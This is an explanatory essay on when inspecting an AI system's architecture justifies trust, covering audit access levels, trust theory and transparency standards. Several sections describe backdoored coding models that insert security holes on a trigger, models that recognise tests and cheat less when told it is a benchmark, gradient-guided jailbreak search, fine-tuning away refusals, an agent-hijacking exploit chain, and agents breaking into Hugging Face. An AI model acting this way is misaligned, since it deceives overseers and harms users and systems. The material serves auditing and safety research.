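# Inspecting the architecture of AI systems: when it justifies trust, and how to test it

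## Architecture, interface and what can be inspected

Inspecting an artificial intelligence (AI) system means examining how its makers built it, what happens inside it while it works, and what it produces. A system's interface is everything a user can send to it and receive from it. For a chatbot, this is the typed questions and the replies. A system's architecture is the layout of its computation, together with the models, tools, memory and channels around that computation. An architecture is inspectable if its makers have built and disclosed it in a way that lets a qualified outsider check claims about how the system works inside.

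Most people form their opinion of an AI system by using its interface, and professional assessors have often had access to little else. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) found in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, as far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of the leading private systems had consisted mainly of sending inputs and studying outputs. Whether that is enough depends on what else can be inspected.

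### Inside a language model

The systems in question are mostly language models, which are neural networks made up of a very large number of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as "if the sum is negative, pass on zero". For example, if a unit has the weights 0.5 and −0.3 and receives the inputs 2 and 1, the sum is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the unit passes on 0.7. If the inputs are 1 and 4, the sum is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, and the unit passes on 0. The unit's output, called its activation, changes with the input, while the weights stay the same. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the one before. A large model has many billions of weights.

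Training software sets those weights automatically. It feeds the network enormous amounts of text, compares the network's guess at the next piece of text with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is a later and usually much shorter round of training on narrower material, for example to make a model follow instructions or refuse certain requests. It changes the weights but normally not the layout, so two models with the same layout can behave very differently.

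Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The transformer, the architecture of most current language models, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens' lists to each token's list, and a block of ordinary units then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

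Many recent models use this loop to write a chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with its flagship model, describes training the model by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before it replies. In this kind of training, software rewards attempts that succeed. People can read a chain of thought, unlike raw activations, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that it records everything that mattered to the answer. Researchers have a measure, called opaque serial depth, of how much step-after-step work a system can do without writing anything readable.

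### Three things people call the architecture

When a company says it has "disclosed its architecture" and its critics say it hasn't, both may be right because they are referring to different things.

Engineers usually use "architecture" to mean the layout of the computation, including how many layers there are, which operations feed which, and whether anything besides tokens carries over from one step to the next. A few pages of code can specify it. The layout limits what the network can compute and in what order, but it reveals almost nothing about what the network has learned, since even the best model's layout produces gibberish with random weights.

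A network's trained contents are its weights and whatever structure training has left in them. They contain what the network has learned, such as knowledge of chemistry or a habit of flattering users. Anyone with the weights and the code can reproduce every step of the computation, but the weights are billions of unlabeled numbers, so having them is not enough to understand what the network has learned.

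An AI product also includes the system around the network: the operator's standing instructions, a search engine, a place to run code, a stored memory, filters on what goes in and out, and other models that check the work or do part of it. These can matter as much as the weights. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks in workplace applications and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, had such an outcome in 18.8% of cases. When the testers gave the same model a written policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. For Astra, the policy made little difference (3.4% against 3.0%). A finding may therefore no longer hold when the network is built into a product or when the product's instructions change.

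### What each kind of access shows

Casper and colleagues sort inspections by what the inspector can reach. The table condenses the main part of their scheme.

| Access | What the inspector gets | Checks this allows | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the inspector's choice | Test sets; attempts to provoke failures by hand or by automated search | The separate parts of the system and the computation behind an answer |
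| White-box | Weights and activations, with the freedom to fine-tune | Tracing a behaviour to parts of the network; attacks guided by the internals; fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities | The training data, the developer's methods and the details of deployment |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, deployment details, results of internal tests | Review of data and methods; better-aimed tests | The running model, unless another form of access comes with it |

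Between black and white lie many shades of grey, such as access to the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next tokens.

White-box access lets a tester inspect the trained contents of a network, but inspecting the surrounding system mostly requires outside-the-box access. A tester who has only the interface may not know that parts of that system exist. Casper and colleagues give the example of input and output filters, which testers cannot study separately with black-box access. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, the network may have learned to refuse, or it may have answered in full and a filter may have caught the reply. The user sees the same result either way, but the difference matters if a thief copies the weights and runs them without the filter, because a network that relied on the filter would then give the explanation.

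Black-box testing does have strengths. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to the way most people already use ChatGPT, and point out that it definitely shows the system's behaviour, whereas evidence from other sources is less conclusive. It is also comparatively cheap, and the same test still works after the developer changes the system's internals. They would make it the minimum for any audit, but grant that it misses some things, including the developers' intentions and whether they followed good practice. How much more access an inspector should get also depends on security and trade secrets, but the difficulty with the interface is a logical one that arises before that question.

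### Agreement on every test

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose behaviour is a very poor guide to its mechanism. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. That idea refines the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

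Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. A huge team of programmers lists all those in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would reply. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue for the full hour without a foolish reply, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of all its clever remarks beforehand.

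Nobody could build such a thing. If the judge could choose from only 1,000 sentences at each of 50 turns, the list would have to contain 1,000<sup>50</sup>, or 10<sup>150</sup>, conversations, and the observable universe holds about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. This weakens the argument only slightly, because Block is disputing a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample that is possible in principle is enough to refute such a claim.

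One could also object that people design every machine, so by Block's argument all machine intelligence would belong to the designers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would come up with its own answers, whereas a programmer wrote each pun in his example. Another objection is that he changes the meaning of "intelligent", a word people normally apply on the basis of performance. Block answers with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Anyone who learns of the trick stops admiring the man's chess, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. Block does not require an intelligent being to work the way humans do, and he accepts that Martians with a quite different psychology could qualify. He claims only that some mechanisms rule intelligence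 out.

A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the conclusion and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

An inspector does not have to settle that dispute to accept the weaker lesson that a record of good behaviour, however long, fits more than one mechanism. Block's machine gives sensible replies to every possible hour of conversation, so a person who wanted only an hour of sensible conversation would have no reason to care how it worked. The mechanism matters in practice once the conversation runs past the hour and the list of replies runs out. Real systems constantly face the same problem, because no test set covers more than a small fraction of what users will type.

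Even a large test set covers only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model could receive. Suppose A and B are two copies of a coding assistant, and someone has fine-tuned B to contain a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it insert a security hole into its code whenever the prompt contains one particular sequence of three tokens. On all other prompts, B answers exactly as A does. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000<sup>3</sup>, or 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup>, possible three-token sequences. A test set of a million prompts, each 1,000 tokens long, has about a billion places where the sequence could occur. If the tokens were random, the chance of hitting the trigger would be about 1 in 125,000. Real text is not random, but whoever planted the rule would presumably pick a phrase that testers have no reason to type, which makes the chance even lower.

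A and B have identical test scores and identical layouts, so neither the test set nor a full and honest description of the layout would reveal the difference between them, which is in the weights. Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures for which black-box methods have proved unreliable. White-box access lets an inspector examine the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find the rule. Researchers now plant faults of this sort on purpose to measure how often inspectors find them.

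### When the model recognises the test

The test itself can trigger a hidden rule, without any secret phrase. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that Hua and colleagues trained in 2025 to behave differently when it detected that it was being tested. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the rule, because each one would have triggered the same test-time behaviour.

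Evaluation awareness can become a concern even if nobody deliberately trains it into a model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment (real use). Many writers also use the term for the change in behaviour that may follow. The evidence that models recognise evaluations is much firmer than the evidence that they then behave differently.

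Li and colleagues assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models directly whether each one was a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. The benchmark measures how well models answer the question when prompted, not how often they would raise it unprompted or act on the answer.

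Findings differ on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes what it does. Knecht and colleagues, whose work *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also summarises, found that reasoning models act much the same when they state that they are under test. Anthropic reported only modest effects for its Claude Opus 4.8. The effect looks larger in one later model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous peralice (2026) gave it a task that left room for cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line moved the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

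Models can behave worse under test than in real use, although the obvious fear is that they behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models did on a test of whether they respect warnings with how they did in comparable situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Much of the gap seems to come from what a model took the test to be about. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the point was to respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they supposed it was to resist malicious planted instructions, presumably because ignoring the warning then looked like the right answer. The matching between test and real cases was only approximate.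 Still, the result suggests that evaluation awareness can lower scores as well as raise them, which makes it hard to correct for by marking every score down a little.

Some evaluators now decline to draw conclusions from low rates of misbehaviour in tests. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. It found verbalised awareness of being evaluated in the model's chain of thought in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo saw little misbehaviour but, according to OpenAI, did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, given this awareness and the short testing time.

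A model can also recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using only internal activations could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Anthropic also looked for a link between such internal signals and behavior. Its readouts tied test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of which way awareness shifted those choices, or by how much. The objection is fair, and experimenters can help address it. In the study by Hua and colleagues, adjusting the model's activations made it behave during a test as it did with real users. This method requires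 access to the activations, which outside testers usually lack for the leading commercial models.

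## When inspection is a good reason for trust

Reading a model's activations can reveal things that its answers don't, but being able to look inside a system is not in itself a reason to trust it. Nobody can test the claim "this architecture is transparent, so trust it" until someone specifies what people are trusting the system to do and what an inspector would have to find for the claim to be false.

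### Trusting a system to do something in particular

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) holds that people always trust a system to keep some contract, a stated or implied expectation such as "it scores loan applicants correctly" or "it does not discriminate by race". A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust also requires risk. Someone who already knows the answer loses nothing when the system gets it wrong, so asking people in an experiment whether they "trust" a model on a trivial task measures very little.

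How much people trust a system can differ from how trustworthy it is. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's ability to keep the contract would change the trust. Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, since both cost money, but if someone secretly made the model worse, the interface would look the same and the user would still trust the model. That trust is unwarranted even if the model is good. Researchers can use this definition to test trust by measuring how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

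The same reasoning applies to disclosures. The two coding assistants described earlier have identical layouts, but one has a backdoor. If a company sells the clean one and publishes its layout, customers might conclude that the assistant won't insert security holes into their code. Their trust in that contract would be unwarranted, because it wouldn't change if the company switched to the backdoored version, which has the same layout. The published layout could still warrant trust in a different contract, for instance that nothing except tokens carries over from one step to the next.

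Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust intrinsic when it comes from a system's reasoning and extrinsic when it comes from its record. For intrinsic trust, the user has to understand the process the model really uses, and that process has to match the user's existing idea of good reasoning. Someone who thinks the number of commas in a text is irrelevant to a decision will trust a model more on learning that it ignores commas. But a layman who doesn't know how a specialist ought to decide gains no intrinsic trust from even the simplest model. Extrinsic trust is like trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. It requires a trustworthy evaluation as well as a trustworthy model. The test cases must resemble the cases that come later, and only a system able to keep the contract should be able to pass.

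Knowing how a model reasons can be useful even when the model performs poorly. Suppose a credit model is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and the groups are equally large. Overall it is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but a loan officer who knows the pattern can still rely on it for salaried applicants.

Most people will never examine a network themselves. They will rely on an expert's opinion, which Jacovi and colleagues count as a source of extrinsic trust. Someone who accepts an inspector's report is therefore in much the same position as someone who accepts a test score, and needs to know how often the inspector's methods give wrong answers.

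### Transparent at which level

*Contextual Trust* (2023) summarises three forms of transparency distinguished by the philosopher Kathleen Creel. Functional transparency means knowing the rules that a program follows as a whole. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, on specific hardware and data.

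A program that averages temperature readings should add them up and divide by their number. A programmer can get this rule right and still write code that skips the last reading. Even correct code can give a wrong result when a sensor sends bad data. Creel gives the example of cosmic rays corrupting sensitive detector equipment, a fault that may be impossible to find without access to the physical machine. Knowing the rule also isn't enough to work out the code, because programmers can write the same rule in many ways.

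Sometimes knowing a program's rules and code is enough to justify trusting it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours suffice for any map, using a program that worked through far more cases than anyone could check by hand. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) holds that, because the procedure and code of such a program are both open, people can provisionally trust it when it runs, even though they can't inspect the run in practice.

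This is a good argument for trusting a system because of how it is built, but it doesn't apply to language models. The procedures that lead to a particular answer are in the weights, not the code, so someone has to work them out by experiment and may get them wrong.

*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) notes that the most useful form of transparency depends on the task. An investigator who wants to know why a delivery robot hit a cyclist needs a record of that run. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system mostly needs to know how the system makes decisions in general.

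### The case for relying on a record

Some philosophers think all this asks for too much. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from the fact that no person can follow most scientific computing. A processor can carry out a billion operations in a second, and a person checking one operation per second would need more than 31 years to check them all. If people had to check the steps behind a result to be justified in believing it, nobody would be justified in believing a climate simulation.

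Their alternative, computational reliabilism, is that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Verification and validation show that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. Robustness analysis shows whether quite different models agree, as when epidemiologists compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. The other two sources are the history of what has worked and failed in earlier programs, and expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

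Durán and Formanek's version of reliabilism, unlike older ones, requires a researcher who relies on a method of checking to be able to give reasons for thinking that the method is itself reliable. If a random number generator that isn't random sets the starting positions in a simulation, nobody should trust the results. Durán and Formanek concede that they can't say where this chain of checking ends.

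In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that looking inside a network can fail to justify its output. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It reached an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it with the labels shuffled at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real pattern in the photos. Durán denies that this justifies believing that a given person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any accepted science of it. Justifying a label by pointing to the functions inside the network that produced it would be circular, because those functions are what is in doubt.

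The charge of circularity works against a developer who defends an output merely by showing how it was produced, but less well against an inspector looking for reasons to disbelieve the output. For instance, finding that the network was responding to facial expressions would be a strong reason to reject its output. Durán grants in a footnote that a defender of explanations could make a similar argument.

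London (2019), as *“Just” accuracy?* summarises his view, argues that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, and that accuracy backed by empirical evidence matters most in a medical AI system. The history of medicine supports him. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because it seemed plausible that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations did as well. A hospital that rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic systems because nobody can explain it may miss diseases it could have caught. *“Just” accuracy?* replies that procedural fairness demands explanations when AI helps to allocate medical resources. That seems right, but it concerns what a hospital owes to patients, and London could accept it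 without changing his mind about what makes a diagnosis credible.

### Where a record stops being enough

A system's track record supports trust only in conditions like those that produced the record. Durán accepts this and says that some systems are only locally reliable. IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success recommending cancer treatments in the United States, although critics have called IBM's claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgement.

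Acting on a prediction can change the conditions that made it correct. Researchers trained a neural network on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. Hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had kept their death rate down. The ranking was correct under existing care. But if a hospital had used it to decide who needed intensive care, asthmatics would have lost that treatment. More tests on the same hospitals' records would have confirmed the ranking, but an inspector who could see that asthma lowered the risk score would have had a reason to ask why.

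Testing can miss rare failures even under stable conditions. A system that fails once in every 1,000 uses will pass 3,000 independent tests without a failure about 5% of the time, since 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.05. Passing all 3,000 tests is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 failures a day for a service that handles ten million daily requests. Testers can rule out lower failure rates by running more tests, but the calculation assumes that they draw test cases from the same population as real requests, and someone who has planted a backdoor will make sure that the two populations differ.

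Aspirin works the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but a language model that recognises tests may behave differently in them. Computational reliabilism can accommodate this, because Durán and Formanek require anyone who relies on the tests to have reasons to think them reliable. For such a model, those reasons must come from something other than more tests of the same kind. Records from real use can supply some of them, for harms that people notice and could tolerate while the records accumulate, and inspection of the network can supply others. So the reliabilists are right that understanding isn't always necessary, but for systems of this kind their own theory gives inspection a substantial role.

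### Questioning a system instead of opening it

Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an article for Warwick Business School, propose treating AI systems the way people treat each other. People believe colleagues without inspecting their brains, each of which has around 100 billion neurons. Instead, they ask for reasons, change an assumption to see whether the answer changes, and point out contradictions with what the other person said earlier. They cross-examine each other because they know that human explanations are often made up after the fact. Chater and Myers think users should keep questioning AI systems this way after release, and that coherent behaviour under questioning may matter more for practical trust than knowledge of the circuitry.

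This is sensible advice for everyday errors. A user who asks a chatbot to defend a legal citation will often discover, without any special access, that the citation is wrong. But all the questioning goes through the interface, so it has every limitation of black-box testing. Block's machine would answer questions for an hour without contradicting itself. Chater and Myers acknowledge that a deceptive system might pass all their checks, and that internal analysis still matters a great deal for safety.

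The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. By their own account, people trust each other partly because they share a cognitive architecture and an evolutionary history. This gives them background knowledge about how the other person is built, which inspection would have to provide for a language model.

### Whether people notice errors when they can see the workings

Even a fully readable model helps only if people use what they can see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a simple model. One version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Another used eight features. Some people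 saw the numbers in the model's formula (the "clear" version), and others saw only its predictions. Every group saw the same predictions for the typical apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the experimenters presented the model.

An apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet appeared near the end of the first three experiments. The model priced it at 3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which was far too high because the formula does not account for how unusual it is to have three bathrooms and one bedroom. The fourth experiment used the same apartment and an even stranger one. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if seeing the model's workings had no effect.

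| Experiment | People recruited | Set-up | Result for the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People with the clear model stayed closer to its inflated price (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Same result (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = 0.847) |
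| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about the unusual layout | Without the warning, people with the clear model again stayed closer to its price (p < 0.001); with it, no significant difference (p = 0.996) |

People who saw the model's workings were thus worse at correcting a serious mistake, unless something made them look at the apartment itself. The displayed numbers probably distracted them. Transparency did have one of its expected benefits in the first experiment, where people with the clear two-feature model were much better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model did, although they would have done better, on average, by accepting them.

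The effect was small in money terms. The variance table for the first experiment implies a gap of about $37,000 between the clear and opaque groups, on an apartment priced at over $1.5 million. The participants were also laypeople working with one kind of model on one task. The researchers themselves used the model's transparency to devise the strange apartments, by noticing how much it added for each bathroom. So the experiments are evidence against expecting busy users to make better decisions when they are shown a model's workings, but they don't show how much the same access helps an inspector whose job is to look for faults. But Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust.

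### Transparency in levels

One existing standard accounts for the different things people need from transparency. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 7001-2021 for autonomous systems, from robots to software that makes recommendations. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A product therefore gets a level for each group and no overall score.

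Each level requires a feature that an assessor can check for. At the lower levels for users, the maker supplies documentation and then interactive training. At the higher levels, the user can ask the system why it has just done something, and then what it would do in a given situation. A buyer can write the desired levels into a specification before anyone builds the system.

This improves on the word "transparent" because a manufacturer can fail to meet it. But checking that a system has a button for explanations is much easier than checking that the explanations are true. A language model could give a fluent answer to "why did you do that?" that has little to do with the computation behind its action.

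### Four conditions

For inspection of an architecture to be a good reason for trust, the four conditions below should all hold. They are a working standard drawn from these arguments, and no standards body has published them. They apply once someone has stated the contract, for example "this assistant does not insert security holes into its users' code". How strictly to apply each condition depends on how much harm a breach would do.

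1. **The list of parts is complete and describes the system in use.** It covers the models, tools, memory, filters and channels between them, as well as the version of the weights. The condition fails if an inspector finds a part that isn't on the list, or if users are getting different weights or operator's instructions from the ones that the inspector examined.

2. **Unread reasoning has a known bound.** Someone can calculate the longest run of step-after-step work that the system can do without writing anything people can read. The condition fails if some part of the system makes that length unlimited or impossible to calculate, or if the system completes a task that takes more unwritten steps than the bound allows. A low bound limits what can go unread, but the written reasoning may still be misleading.

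3. **Explanations of the network predict what it does.** If an inspector says that a certain part of the network produces refusals, then neutralising that part should stop the refusals and leave unrelated abilities mostly intact. The condition fails if the refusals continue, or if the explanation predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs no better than a simple guess would.

4. **Inspectors find faults at a known rate.** Researchers can measure the rate by planting faults in test models. The condition fails if nobody has measured it for faults of the relevant kind, if it is too low for the contract, or if the inspectors report faults in clean models about as often as in faulty ones.

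The detection rate determines how much trust a clean report justifies. Suppose 10% of systems contain a hidden fault and inspectors never raise false alarms. If they find 60% of the faults, then out of 1,000 systems they pass 900 sound ones and 40 faulty ones, so a system with a clean report still has a 4.3% chance of being faulty (40 out of 940). If they find 95%, they pass only 5 faulty ones, and the chance drops to about 0.6%. If they find none, the chance stays at 10%, however much access they had.

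## What inspectors are allowed to see

Whether inspectors can check those four conditions depends largely on what the developer lets them see. To confirm that a list of parts is complete, they need documents, code and staff who will answer questions. To bound the amount of unread reasoning, they need the layout of the computation, and to test an explanation of the network, they need its weights and activations. They can measure their detection rate on models they have trained themselves, but that rate is a poor guide to how well they will do on a company's model if the company gives them less access than they had to their own.

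### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because many useful techniques need more access.

Even a little more access helps. Suppose a model that replies without a chain of thought answers "yes" to a dangerous request 0.1% of the time. A tester who sees only the replies and asks 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never getting a "yes" (0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.37). A tester who can also see the probabilities of the possible next tokens can read off the 0.1% after a single run.

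Gradients help more. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how much a small change to each part of the input, or to each weight, would change the output. Suppose a tester wants to find 20 tokens that make a model comply with a forbidden request when added to it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000 ways to replace one of the 20. With black-box access, the tester has to run the model once for every replacement they try. With gradients, one pass forwards and backwards through the network roughly estimates the effect of all million replacements, and the tester can then run the few hundred most promising. The estimates are often wrong, but repeating the procedure still tends to find an attack much faster than guessing. A black-box tester can try attacks that worked on an open model, in the hope that they transfer, but if these fail, that is weaker evidence of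 safety than if attacks built using the model's own internals fail.

Fine-tuning access lets an auditor test whether a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent still knows how. The auditor retrains the model slightly to stop it refusing, which a thief with a copy of the weights could also do. The demand for this access is not new. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement about GPT-4 from the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced AI models. The centre had tested GPT-4 before release, but it said it would need to experiment on the final version and do its own fine-tuning to judge the launched model's risky abilities reliably.

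Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box results can mislead. A lending model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. A developer who knows the tests in advance can correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Outside-the-box access can help auditors decide where to look for weaknesses. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) understand the system's architecture. CAISI later found two security holes in the released product. Other protections in the design at first seemed to make the holes useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half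 the time. An attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that CAISI needed the early access to find this, though combining weaknesses in different components is presumably easier for auditors who know how the components fit together.

Some parts of a system have no public interface, so an inspector with only an ordinary customer's access cannot test them. In early 2026, for example, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

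### What tests from outside do better

While lobbying the European Union over its draft AI law in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, though there is a good case for part of it.

Cen and Alur made two points in favour of black-box tests, that they show what a system does and that they keep working when the internals change. Both matter a great deal to a regulator comparing companies. The regulator can send the same 1,000 requests to three models and count the harmful replies, whether or not all three are transformers. Tools for reading activations don't carry over like this. A classifier that detects lying from one model's activations will usually be useless on another's, because the same position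 in the list of activations means something different there.

These are good reasons to keep black-box tests, but not to stop at them. Anyone with white-box access can run every black-box test as well, so Casper and colleagues are asking for an addition. (Documents alone are another matter, since nobody can run a test on a document.)

A test that works on every architecture can't, by itself, show that a new architecture is harder to inspect. Suppose a company replaces its model with one that does much more of its reasoning without writing it down. The old test still runs and the score may not change, but someone reading the chain of thought sees less of how the model arrived at its answers.

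Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results otherwise. "We found no dangerous behaviour" is stronger evidence after a month with access to the model's weights than after a week of typing prompts.

### Three levels of access

To make such statements easier to compare, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people group together as "access": access to the model, information about the model, and time. It uses the first two to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

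| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and replies, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as token probabilities or some activations | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities; a release decision that depends on the evaluation; or a case where privacy-preserving tools make white-box access practical |

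AL1 is enough for basic assurance and for finding some weaknesses. It can be more useful if the company supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and turns off the filters, because the evaluator can then estimate what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards block. A readable chain of thought helps the evaluator distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming.

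At AL2, evaluators can draw out a model's abilities more effectively. Information about its training data, safeguards and internal test results also lets them look for the company's blind spots and check its claims. AL3 probably allows the most accurate assessment of risk. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with deeper access to miss fewer dangerous abilities and report fewer that aren't there.

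Time matters as much as either, because evaluators can't use information they don't have time to read. They have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they got six days on site, spread over three visits. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the investigators had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

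The arrangements that companies made in the autumn of 2026 do not fit the levels, which pair more access to the model with more information about it.

### Anthropic and METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk to staff directly. The company added that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

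Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

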